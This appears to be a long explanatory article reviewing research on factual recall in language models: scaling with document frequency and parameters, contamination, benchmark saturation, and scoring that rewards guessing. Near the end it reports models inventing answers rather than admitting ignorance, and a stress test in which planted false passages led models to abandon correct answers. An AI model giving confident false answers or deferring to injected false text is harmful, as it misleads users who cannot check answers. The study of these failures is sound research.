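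They then tested BLOOM, a family of open models with up to 176 billion parameters, on TriviaQA with four solved examples in the prompt. The largest model's accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents in the training data to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000, or roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model also scored over four times as high as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. A second family of models, trained on different text, showed the same pattern. Results on Natural Questions did too, though scores were lower overall.

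Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 documents, since quiz writers avoid the most obscure ones.

### Is the number of documents the cause?

The number of documents that mention the subject also predicts accuracy across all the questions, as does the number that mention the answer. This could mean that models do better on famous subjects, whether or not the text connects them with the answer. But among questions with fewer than five documents that mention both the subject and the answer, neither count predicts accuracy.

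Questions about rare facts are evidently no harder to understand than other questions. Kandpal and colleagues found that the annotators of Natural Questions, who had a Wikipedia page in front of them, agreed with each other most on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. Models given the right paragraph also did best on those questions. Rare facts could still be harder to remember for some reason other than their rarity.

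The best evidence comes from a retraining experiment. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document they had counted for those questions, about 30% of C4. Then they trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that lost many documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few documents to begin with, so the deletion could lower accuracy only slightly there.

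The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues didn't correct for this, because they compared the models only on the questions whose documents they had deleted. A model trained on C4 with a random 30% removed would have been a better comparison. Still, a slight general decline is unlikely to explain a large drop on the questions that lost the most documents.

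### How large a model do rare facts need?

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts. They plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant training documents against the logarithm of model size. The points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.98). By extending the line, they calculated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match the accuracy of people or of a strong system that searches for its answers, though the paper's introduction mentions 10¹⁵.

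Neither figure is a reliable forecast. The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, and a model with 10¹⁸ parameters would be almost 6 million times the size of the largest. The line probably also has the wrong shape. On Li's questions, accuracy within each tier of rarity followed an S-shaped curve, which starts nearly flat and then rises steeply. A line fitted to the flat part greatly overestimates the model size needed to reach the goal.

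Searching for relevant text is a quicker way to improve accuracy than building a larger model. Kandpal and colleagues used word matching to find three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question and added them to the prompt. Accuracy rose no matter how many training documents covered the fact, and especially for rare facts.

### Facts that the training text never states

Kandpal and colleagues dropped every question with a count of zero because a zero usually meant the entity linker had made a mistake. Their results therefore don't cover facts missing from the training text. *NanoKnow* covers such facts using nanochat, a family of small models trained on a known collection of 97 million educational web pages.

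For each of the 3,610 NQ-Open test questions, a search program fetched the 100 pages that best matched the question. A second program looked for an accepted answer on those pages, and a language model then checked whether the surrounding text answered the question. This last step removes pages that contain the answer only by coincidence. For example, the answer key lists "South Carolina" for a question about who won last year's women's college basketball championship, but a page about a different team's loss to South Carolina contains those words without answering the question.

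The collection contained an answer to 66.2% of the questions. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters got 19.6% of these right, compared with 0.8% of the rest (about 10 out of 1,220). A few of those 10 may have been lucky guesses, and the search may have missed the right page for others.

Roughly three in five of the model's wrong answers concern facts that it had a chance to learn. Of all 3,610 questions, it missed about 53% even though its training text contained the answer, and 34% because, as far as the search could tell, the text didn't.

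Frequency explains some of these failures. The models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 supporting pages as on those with one to five. When the prompt included a passage, accuracy still rose with frequency, but less steeply. The smallest model, with 561 million parameters, did not become more accurate as frequency increased. *NanoKnow* suggests that this model lacks the capacity to memorize, but the model also scored below 3% when the prompt contained the answer. It probably couldn't answer questions at all, so its results are weak evidence about memory.

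### One formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalog, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A program checked each reference's title, authors, year, publisher and identifier against several catalogs, and another model judged whether the reference was relevant. These checks gave a quality score between 0 and 1.

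The formula comes from 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 × log₁₀ *S* − 5.19), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

*P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The paper doesn't give the unit of *P*, but the numbers only make sense if it is billions. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, following an S-shaped curve that is steepest where its value is 0.5.

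A 70-billion-parameter model and the topic of environmental science, which has about 248,000 works, fall almost exactly in the middle of the curve.

| Parameters | Works on the topic | *z* | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 248,000 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 700 billion | 248,000 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| 70 billion | 2.48 million | 0.48 | 0.62 |

On a scale of 0 to 100, ten times the parameters add 31 points to quality here, and ten times the works add 11. Smith and colleagues also fitted straight lines, which give smaller effects because they have to cover the flat ends of the curve as well as its steeper middle. These lines give about 22 points for ten times the parameters within the Llama family, and about 8 for ten times the works. For Llama models, 22 points is closer to the data than 31. Quality rose from 32 to 64 between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama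 3.1, or about 19 points per tenfold increase.

If one topic has a tenth as many works as another, the formula implies that a model needs about 10^(0.46/1.48) ≈ 2 times as many parameters to do equally well on it.

Smith and colleagues explain the curve by interference. In their account, a model represents each fact as a direction in a space with *N* dimensions. There are many more facts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, so a hundred times as many dimensions would reduce the overlap to a tenth. A fact that appears often in training leaves a stronger signal, and the model recalls it if that signal is stronger than the interference from other facts. The data fit this theory, but other theories could also predict an S-shaped curve.

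The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, while those that the 405-billion-parameter version recalled had a median of 806, so the larger model could evidently recall less famous papers. The smallest Llama mostly invented references or repeated itself. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

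Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and adding the number of works on the topic raises this to 60%. But the number of works is a crude measure of frequency, because it doesn't show how often any particular paper appears in the training text. The models also chose which papers to list, and a large topic has more famous papers to choose from. Nobody has tested the formula on quiz questions, although its effect of 8 to 11 points for a tenfold increase in works is close to the 10 points BLOOM gained on TriviaQA for a tenfold increase in documents.

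Smith and colleagues' forecast for rare topics is much less pessimistic than that of Kandpal and colleagues. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are enormous but far below 10¹⁵. The tasks differ, but much of the gap between the forecasts probably comes from using an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line.

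### More parameters or more text?

Within a single family of models, the same formula explains 74% to 94% of the variation. Scores differ a lot between families. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, which is the same size, scored 0.05. Training must account for most of that difference, and the amount of text is the simplest part of training to compare.

DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla allow a fairly clean comparison. They have similar designs and learned from the same sources in slightly different proportions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the computation that training takes:

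computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens of text, which works out to 5.0 × 10²³ operations. It trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla was therefore a smaller model trained on more text with about the same amount of computation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports both models' closed-book scores in percent.

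| Test | Examples in the prompt | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | none | 10.1 | 16.6 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 24.5 | 31.5 |
| Natural Questions | 64 | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA, unfiltered | none | 52.8 | 67.0 |
| TriviaQA, unfiltered | 5 | 63.6 | 73.2 |
| TriviaQA, unfiltered | 64 | 61.3 | 72.3 |
| TriviaQA, filtered | 64 | 57.2 | 64.6 |

Chinchilla scored 7 to 14 points higher than Gopher in every setting, although it had room for only about a quarter as many facts. Gopher, like its smaller version, was limited by how much text it was trained on rather than by how many facts it could store.

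Kandpal and colleagues argue that more data would do little to help models recall rare facts, since five times as much text usually brings only small gains. Different collections also tend to cover the same facts. The document counts for TriviaQA questions in five collections had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. But their own results suggest that five times as many documents would bring a gain of about 7 points (10 × log₁₀ 5), which is not negligible. Chinchilla gained at least that much from 4.7 times as much text, despite being smaller.

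Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter has become a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that it is best only for predicting text as well as possible on a fixed training budget. Developers often go far beyond it because a small model is cheaper to run. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that its 13-billion-parameter model competed with GPT-3 and Chinchilla on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

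### Which text, and in what form?

A model trained on plenty of text can still learn few facts if the text focuses on other things. Noever and McKee gave five open models the same 1,384 *Jeopardy!* clues. Microsoft's Phi-3, with 14 billion parameters, got 58.2% right, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 67.9% and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 71.5%. Noever and McKee attribute Phi-3's lower score to its training text, which favored reasoning and code over general knowledge. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible because the developers of the Phi models weren't trying to teach them facts.

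Training can also concentrate on the facts within a text. In ordinary pretraining, T5 filled in gaps placed at random, often over words that carry no information about the world. Roberts and colleagues gave it extra pretraining, called salient span masking, in which every gap was a name or a date. In the sentence about Roosevelt's birth, T5 would have to fill in "Franklin D. Roosevelt" or "January 1882". The extra pretraining raised the 11-billion-parameter model's score on TriviaQA from 42.3% to 51.0%. This gain of 8.7 points is larger than the 7.2 points T5 gained by growing from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters.

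Training a model on rewritten versions of a text teaches it facts more effectively than repeating the text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose ways of studying each document, such as paraphrasing it, putting its events on a timeline or linking it to related facts. The model then carried out each proposal, and they used its output as new training text. To compare this with simpler methods, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 difficult factual questions.

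| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% |
| No extra training, but the article in the prompt | 65.9% |

After Active Reading, the model did nearly as well from memory as the original model did when given the article. Most questions could be answered from any method's rewritten texts, and the Active Reading texts didn't contain more of the answers. They were more varied, which Lin and colleagues think is why they worked better.

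Lin and colleagues then applied the method to 6 million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens. They trained the same Llama model on this text and an equal amount of ordinary text, making four passes over both. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, while a Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%. Scores rose much less on TriviaQA, from 64.3% to 68.5%, and on Natural Questions, from 29.0% to 31.2%. Some of the improvement could come from the extra ordinary text.

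The gains may be smaller because ordinary web text already repeats most of TriviaQA's facts often enough for models to recall them. Model size still matters more on TriviaQA, since the 405-billion-parameter model scored 82.7%.

### Training without names

*Knowledgeless Language Models* did the opposite by anonymizing its training text. A program replaced the names in each document with labels such as "PERSON184", using the same label each time a name recurred. It left dates and numbers unchanged and missed about one name in eight. The researchers trained models in pairs, one on the original text and one on the anonymized text, and then fine-tuned both on each test. The table shows some of the results in percent.

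| Test | Parameters | Original text | Anonymized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, without a passage | 3 billion | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| Natural Questions, with a passage | 3 billion | 22.1 | 26.9 |
| Natural Questions, with Wikipedia search | 1.7 billion | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, with Wikipedia search | 1.7 billion | 52.8 | 63.4 |

*Knowledgeless Language Models* concludes that models without stored facts rely more on the text they receive. Their loss of recall is less informative than it looks, because the program that removed names from the training data also removed them from the test questions. No model can answer from memory where "PERSON1" was born, whatever facts it has stored.

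The labels might also make reading easier, because a passage contains only a few of them and the model can pick one instead of spelling out an unfamiliar name. The paper reports that its results held up across different ways of anonymizing the test questions, so the gains in reading are probably real. But it is hard to tell how much of them comes from the model having fewer memories that interfere with reading. The main results don't include RACE, whose invented characters would make it a good test of this.

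### Knowing the fact or knowing the question

A closed-book test measures recall of facts from a model's training text, so it is fair for the answers to appear there. The test is contaminated when the training text contains the test question itself along with its answer. For example, a model can learn from a history page that the Dodecanese Campaign inspired *The Guns of Navarone*. If it instead sees TriviaQA's exact question and answer on a quiz page, it may learn only to complete that question, and might then fail when asked which campaign inspired the film.

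TriviaQA's questions came from quiz websites, so web pages containing them existed before the dataset did. Counting the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer doesn't show whether a model learned the fact from a quiz page or from other text, because the count includes both. But when 10,000 documents mention both the subject and the answer, most of them can't be quiz pages.

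OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text with a program that cut out any 13-word sequence that also appeared in a test, along with the text around it. A bug made the program fail on long documents such as books. OpenAI discovered the bug only after training, and retraining would have cost too much. It therefore ran the same comparison as for RACE, using sequences of 10 words for TriviaQA and 11 for Natural Questions.

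| | Questions with overlap | Score with overlap | Score without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1,390 of 7,993 | 70.8% | 71.3% |
| Natural Questions | 52 of 3,610 | 32.7% | 29.8% |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 did no better on the questions that overlapped with its training data. Those questions might have been harder to begin with, which would hide an advantage. But even if the overlap had raised GPT-3's score on them by 10 points, its total score would have risen by only 1.7 points. On Natural Questions, only 52 questions overlapped, which is too few to measure an effect, and they could change the total score by at most 1.4 points.

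The comparison can't detect reworded questions. Many Google queries are also shorter than 11 words, so the program may have missed pages that quote the query without the answer right after it. GPT-3's scores are probably not inflated by much, but the evidence for this is stronger for TriviaQA than for Natural Questions.

As with RACE, newer models need their own checks. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched very large text collections for questions from other benchmarks and sorted the matches by whether the question appeared with its original answer, with a reworded answer, or alone. A large majority of the matches included the answer. Cleaning the text doesn't necessarily help, since *Gaperon* (2025) found that some programs for selecting high-quality text increase the share of leaked test questions. It looked at MMLU, a set of exam questions, but a program that selects informative pages might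 well select quiz pages too.

The most convincing way to rule out contamination is to use questions that didn't exist when the model was trained. Noever and McKee's main model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, answered 67.0% of all the *Jeopardy!* clues and 65% of the 8,950 that aired after its training ended. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 96% of 300 older clues and 95% of 300 newer ones. Writers reuse facts, so some new clues may resemble old ones, but both models had clearly learned much more than a list of past clues. TriviaQA and Natural Questions have no new questions, so a tester would have to write some about the same facts and see whether the model's score falls.

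## How do current models score, and what do the tests miss?

The best models now answer about nine in ten TriviaQA questions from memory, so the test hardly distinguishes between them, though it still works well for small models. Scores on Natural Questions are much lower, partly because its answer key accepts few answers. Neither test measures whether a model that lacks an answer responds with "I don't know" or a made-up answer, but newer tests are designed to.

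### Recent scores

The table gives closed-book scores in percent from papers published in 2026. The three DeepSeek results come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company's report on its own models, and the Llama-3.1-8B results come from *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026). *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* tested GPT-5.2, the only model in the table that isn't a base model. The other results come from *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), which compared two small models that Vollmer trained, called Metis-1.6, with 27 other base models, using identical prompts and scoring.

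| Model | Parameters | Examples in the prompt | Marking | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | unpublished | 0 | lenient | 90.8 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 5 | exact match | 85.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 5 | exact match | 83.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 5 | exact match | 82.8 | – |
| Trinity Nano | 6.1 billion | 5 | answer matching | 70.1 | – |
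| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | – | exact match | 65.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.0 billion | 5 | answer matching | 65.1 | – |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 7.6 billion | 5 | answer matching | 63.9 | – |
| Metis-1.6 Logos | 10.2 billion | 5 | answer matching | 60.2 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 5 | answer matching | 59.5 | – |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 billion | 5 | answer matching | 19.5 | – |

GPT-5.2's five-point lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro is poor evidence that it has more factual knowledge, because it was tested under easier conditions. It could reason before answering, and it was graded under the lenient rule, which only required its answer to contain an accepted one.

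Different papers report similar TriviaQA scores for the same model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.3% in *Mixture-of-Memories*, 65.0% when Chen and colleagues tested it and 64.3% when Lin and colleagues did. On Natural Questions, it scored 29.0% in Lin and colleagues' test but 17.2% in *Mixture-of-Memories*. The prompts likely differed, and Natural Questions scores depend heavily on the form of the answer. The model's F1 on Natural Questions in *Mixture-of-Memories* was 27.0, so many of the rejected answers shared words with an accepted one.

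### Who still reports these tests?

Some developers of large models have stopped using these tests. *DeepSeek-V4*, from June 2026, reports TriviaQA but not Natural Questions. By September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) had dropped TriviaQA too but kept the harder SimpleQA Verified. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) cites neither TriviaQA nor Natural Questions.

Researchers who work on small models or compare model designs still use TriviaQA and Natural Questions. *MobileMoE* (2026), about models small enough to run on a phone, and *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) both give the model five examples and mark its answers by exact match. Vollmer uses TriviaQA only for base models, and SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience for models with further training.

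TriviaQA is still worth using for small models because it separates them better than SimpleQA Verified does. The base models that Vollmer tested scored from 19.5% to at least 70.1% on TriviaQA, but only from 1.5% to 6.7% on SimpleQA Verified. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 questions, so chance alone can move a score of 4% by more than a point in either direction, and most of the differences between small models on it are not meaningful. SimpleQA Verified is better at separating DeepSeek's large models, which score from 28.3% to 55.2% on it but are within three points of each other on TriviaQA.

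### Recall and exam knowledge come apart

A model that does well on exam questions can be mediocre at recalling facts. The table compares scores on TriviaQA and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, for six of the base models in Vollmer's comparison. Both tests gave the models five examples in the prompt. The active parameter counts exclude the token embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers.

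| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1 7B | 7.6 billion | 6.8 billion | 63.9 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | 7.0 billion | 64.9 | 76.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 8.4 billion | 8.0 billion | 61.5 | 71.7 |
| Trinity Nano | 6.1 billion | 0.6 billion | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 66.5 | 66.2 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 6.9 billion | 1.1 billion | 65.5 | 55.1 |

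Trinity Nano beats Falcon-H1 by 6 points on TriviaQA but loses to it by 11 on MMLU. The other models follow the same pattern. The three mixture-of-experts models, which use about a billion parameters at a time, are ahead on TriviaQA and behind on MMLU. This is consistent with experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, who found that recall depends on total parameters and that reasoning benefits more from active ones.

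Training data could also explain part of the difference. Adding a lot of exam-style text will raise a model's MMLU score more than its TriviaQA score. The amount of text explains less, because OLMoE recalled slightly more than Falcon-H1 despite training on 5 trillion tokens rather than 12 trillion.

The most extreme case in Vollmer's tables is Nanbeige 4.2 3B, which scored 75.5% on MMLU but 27.9% on TriviaQA. I doubt missing facts explain the whole gap, because Nanbeige also did unusually badly on DROP, a reading test with written answers. It may have had trouble producing short answers in the expected form.

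Large models show the same split. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the new model's world knowledge as comparable to that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This holds on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, where V4.1-Flash scored 74.1% and V4-Pro 73.5%. But on SimpleQA Verified, V4.1-Flash scored 42.3% and V4-Pro 55.2%. A gap in recall of rare facts is unsurprising, since V4.1-Flash has about a third as many parameters in its main network.

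### Is TriviaQA saturated?

A test is saturated when better models no longer score noticeably higher. This can happen because the models know nearly all the answers, or because the answer key is wrong for the questions they still miss.

Results from DeepSeek's models suggest that TriviaQA is close to this point. Between V3.2 and V4-Pro, the share of wrong answers fell by more than a third on SimpleQA Verified, from 71.7% to 44.8%, and by about a seventh on TriviaQA, from 16.7% to 14.4%. V4-Pro knows many more rare facts, but few of them helped with the TriviaQA questions that V3.2 missed. Either those questions are about even rarer facts, or V3.2 missed many of them for reasons other than not knowing the facts.

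Faulty answer keys can't explain all of V4-Pro's misses. GPT-5.2 scored 91.5% in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* when prompted to think step by step, so at least that share of the questions must have a key that a good answer can match, apart from a few where the model repeated the key's mistake. At most about 8.5% of the questions therefore have an unusable key, but V4-Pro missed 14.4%. In the remaining cases, V4-Pro must have either failed to produce the fact or given a right answer in a form that exact match rejects.

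Only a check by hand can separate these causes. Roberts and colleagues did one for T5 on Natural Questions, and the same method would work here. Suppose that a person read a sample of V4-Pro's rejected answers and found that 60% were right. Its corrected score would be

85.6 + 0.6 × 14.4 ≈ 94.2%.

If only 10% were right, the score would be 87%, and TriviaQA could still measure progress. An easier first step is to look for questions on which strong models from different developers give the same answer but the key has a different one. Some of the models' answers will be popular misconceptions, but in many cases the key will be wrong.

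Natural Questions looks far from saturated, since GPT-5.2 got only 58.1% even with the instruction to think step by step. But nobody knows what a perfect score would be. About one development question in fifteen has a wrong answer in the key, and more than half of the questions have several plausible answers. Suppose that half have two equally good answers and the key lists only one. A model that knew everything and picked one answer at random would score

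50% + 50% × 0.5 = 75%.

The real answer keys often list more than one answer, so the limit may be higher than this. Still, a model's score on Natural Questions could stop rising well below 100%, and the test would look unsolved even though it could no longer measure improvement.

### What plain accuracy hides

On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so two models with the same score can behave very differently. Here are two invented models that were each asked 100 questions.

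| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Right when it gives an answer | 60% | 86% |
| Guessed, out of the questions it didn't get right | 100% | 25% |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 20 | 50 |

Accuracy doesn't show that someone who can't check the answers would be much better off with Model B, which gives 10 false answers instead of 40.

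Accuracy also rewards guessing. If a guess has a probability *p* of being right, it adds *p* points on average, while declining to answer adds nothing, so guessing always pays. If Model B guessed on its 30 open questions and got a fifth of them right, its accuracy would rise to 66% and it would overtake Model A. It would also have given 24 more false answers. If each wrong answer instead costs a point, a guess is worth

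*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

which is positive only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

Few-shot prompts make the problem worse because every TriviaQA or NQ-Open example has an answer, so the prompt never shows a base model that "I don't know" is a possible response. The unanswerable questions in the original Natural Questions wouldn't have helped much, because recognising that a page lacks an answer is a different skill from recognising the limits of one's own memory.

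### SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

OpenAI's SimpleQA, published in 2024, has 4,326 human-written questions on ten topics. Its writers looked for questions with one indisputable answer that doesn't change over time. They also selected questions that GPT-4 sometimes got wrong, which is why scores are much lower than on TriviaQA. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so testers can see how often the tested model declines to answer and how often it is right when it does answer.

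In 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a revision of SimpleQA that keeps 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, corrected faulty answers and evened out the topics.

Reports on base models often leave out the part of SimpleQA's scoring that makes it different. *DeepSeek-V4* gives each model 25 solved examples and marks by exact match, while Vollmer gives five and matches the answer text. Both report ordinary accuracy, which treats a wrong guess no worse than a blank answer. Scored this way, SimpleQA is the same kind of test as TriviaQA, with harder questions.

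Developers can also train for this kind of question. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a training set built by extracting facts from Wikipedia articles and having a model turn each one into a short-answer or multiple-choice question. When the developers added this set to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training, the model's score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA rose from 40.2% to 50.2%. Some of the gain is probably real recall, as with the rewritten articles of Lin and colleagues, and some may be practice with the format. Scores on this version aren't comparable with ordinary SimpleQA scores, because the model only has to recognise the answer.

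AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong guesses more heavily. Its main score adds a point for each right answer, deducts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining to answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. Model A would get 20 and Model B 50.

Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a "hallucination rate". This is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. Model A's rate would be 100% and Model B's 25%. The rate shows nothing about how much a model knows, and one that always declined would score a perfect 0%. To find out how often a user gets a false answer, it has to be combined with accuracy:

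false answers = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

A model with a hallucination rate of 60% that got half of the questions right would give false answers to 30% of all the questions. A model with a lower rate of 50% that got only a fifth right would give false answers to 40%.

AA-Omniscience results, too, can be reported as plain accuracy. Vollmer gives Falcon-H1 7B a score of 12.8 after chat training. This must be the percentage of right answers, because a model that answered everything and got 12.8% right would score about −74 on the firm's own scale.

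### Everyday knowledge and other languages

TriviaQA and Natural Questions are in English, and neither has topic labels that would show which subjects a model is bad at. Mosolova and Seddah built TriviaRoomQA, described in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, to address both limitations. It has 3,300 multiple-choice questions on 110 topics, each in English, French, Italian, Spanish, German and Dutch, plus 5,340 in French only. They tested 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

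The models did well on history, geography and science, and worse on celebrities, music, films and news. All 30 gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India. Only four correctly answered what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant. Many more people could answer the question about the pin than the one about the sphere, so a fact's familiarity to people is a poor guide to whether a model will get it right. Encyclopedias and educational sites give the sphere's dimensions in a sentence that a model can learn, while details of a film may be scattered across reviews and fan pages.

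Average accuracy was 51% in English and French, 47% in Italian, 46% in German and Spanish, and 45% in Dutch. The questions were the same, so a model that can recall a fact in one language can't always recall it in another. Some models dropped much more than the average. Olmo-3.1-32B fell from 45% in English to 33% in Spanish, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. French scores were probably so high because several of the models had extra training in French.

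I trust the comparison between languages more than the comparison between models. Salamandra-7B scored 59% in English, while Qwen3.5-27B, which is almost four times as large and much newer, scored 50%. The main tests compared the probabilities of the four answer texts and left out the chat template, so a model trained heavily for conversation could lose points without being less able to answer the questions.

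### Questions with more than one documented answer

The usual tests give full marks for one accepted answer, even if reliable sources disagree. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested whether models know about such disagreements. Their benchmark, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions for which at least two answers are on record. They built it in four steps:

1. Take web documents that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, because these contain many rare facts.
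2. Have a language model find pairs of documents that disagree about the same detail, such as a date.
3. Have another model write a question and list the conflicting answers.
4. Keep the question only if independent, authoritative sources support each answer and human reviewers agree.

A judge then grades each response as complete recall (all the answers and nothing false), partial recall (some of the answers and nothing false) or failed recall.

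| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

Kimi K3 scored highest of the 32 models. It would have scored almost 98% on an ordinary test that accepts any listed answer, which would make the benchmark look saturated. Pan and colleagues also counted the documents supporting each of two conflicting answers. The number supporting the more common answer predicted whether a model knew the fact at all, while the number supporting the less common one was more closely linked to whether the model gave both answers. This extends Kandpal and colleagues' finding that recall depends on how many documents cover a fact.

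Complete recall isn't always the better response, though. For Mother Teresa's date of birth, the two listed answers are August 26 and August 27, 1910. She was born on the 26th and baptized on the 27th, which she regarded as her true birthday. A model that gives only the 26th is right, but its answer counts as partial. A model may also have stored both dates and give only the one it treats as correct, so partial recall doesn't prove that the other date is missing from its parameters. I read the 52% as a useful measure of how often models mention a disagreement, not as the share of such facts they have fully learned.

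### Why keep the old tests?

One reason to keep using TriviaQA and Natural Questions is that their closed-book scores go back to T5 and GPT-3, so they can show how recall changed between 2020 and 2026. A newer test could show this only if someone ran the old models on it.

Researchers also use these tests in experiments, where a high score is often an advantage. To check whether altering a model has damaged its recall, as in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, they need questions the model could answer before the change. A small model answers so few SimpleQA Verified questions correctly that such a check would detect very little.

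In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used TriviaQA and Natural Questions to study why models make things up. In two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they replaced the output of one small component at a time with its average value and measured how much less creative the model's stories became. They then disabled each of the ten components that mattered most for creativity while the model answered factual questions. Disabling several of these raised exact-match accuracy on both tests, by clearly more than disabling 200 randomly chosen components did.

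This is fairly good evidence that some of the same machinery contributes to inventing both stories and facts. But Glazer and colleagues count every answer that fails exact match as a hallucination, including right answers in the wrong form and "I don't know". They did check that the answers hadn't simply become shorter.

TriviaQA's original documents are now also used to study what a model does when a text contradicts its memory. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) first asked each of 15 systems TriviaQA questions without any text and kept the questions that system answered correctly. They then supplied a passage with the answer changed to a false one of the same type, for example from the video game *Tomb Raider* to *Uncharted*. The table shows how often the systems switched to the false answer, averaged over three positions of the answer in the passage.

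| Systems | Told to put the documents first | Allowed to rely on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Seven large models, including GPT-5.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four models trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The higher figures partly reflect obedience, because under the stricter instruction the models had to follow the documents even if the documents seemed mistaken. The right-hand column is more worrying, because models trained to search abandoned a right answer more than a third of the time even though the instructions allowed them to keep it. Each system had its own set of questions, so small differences between systems mean little.

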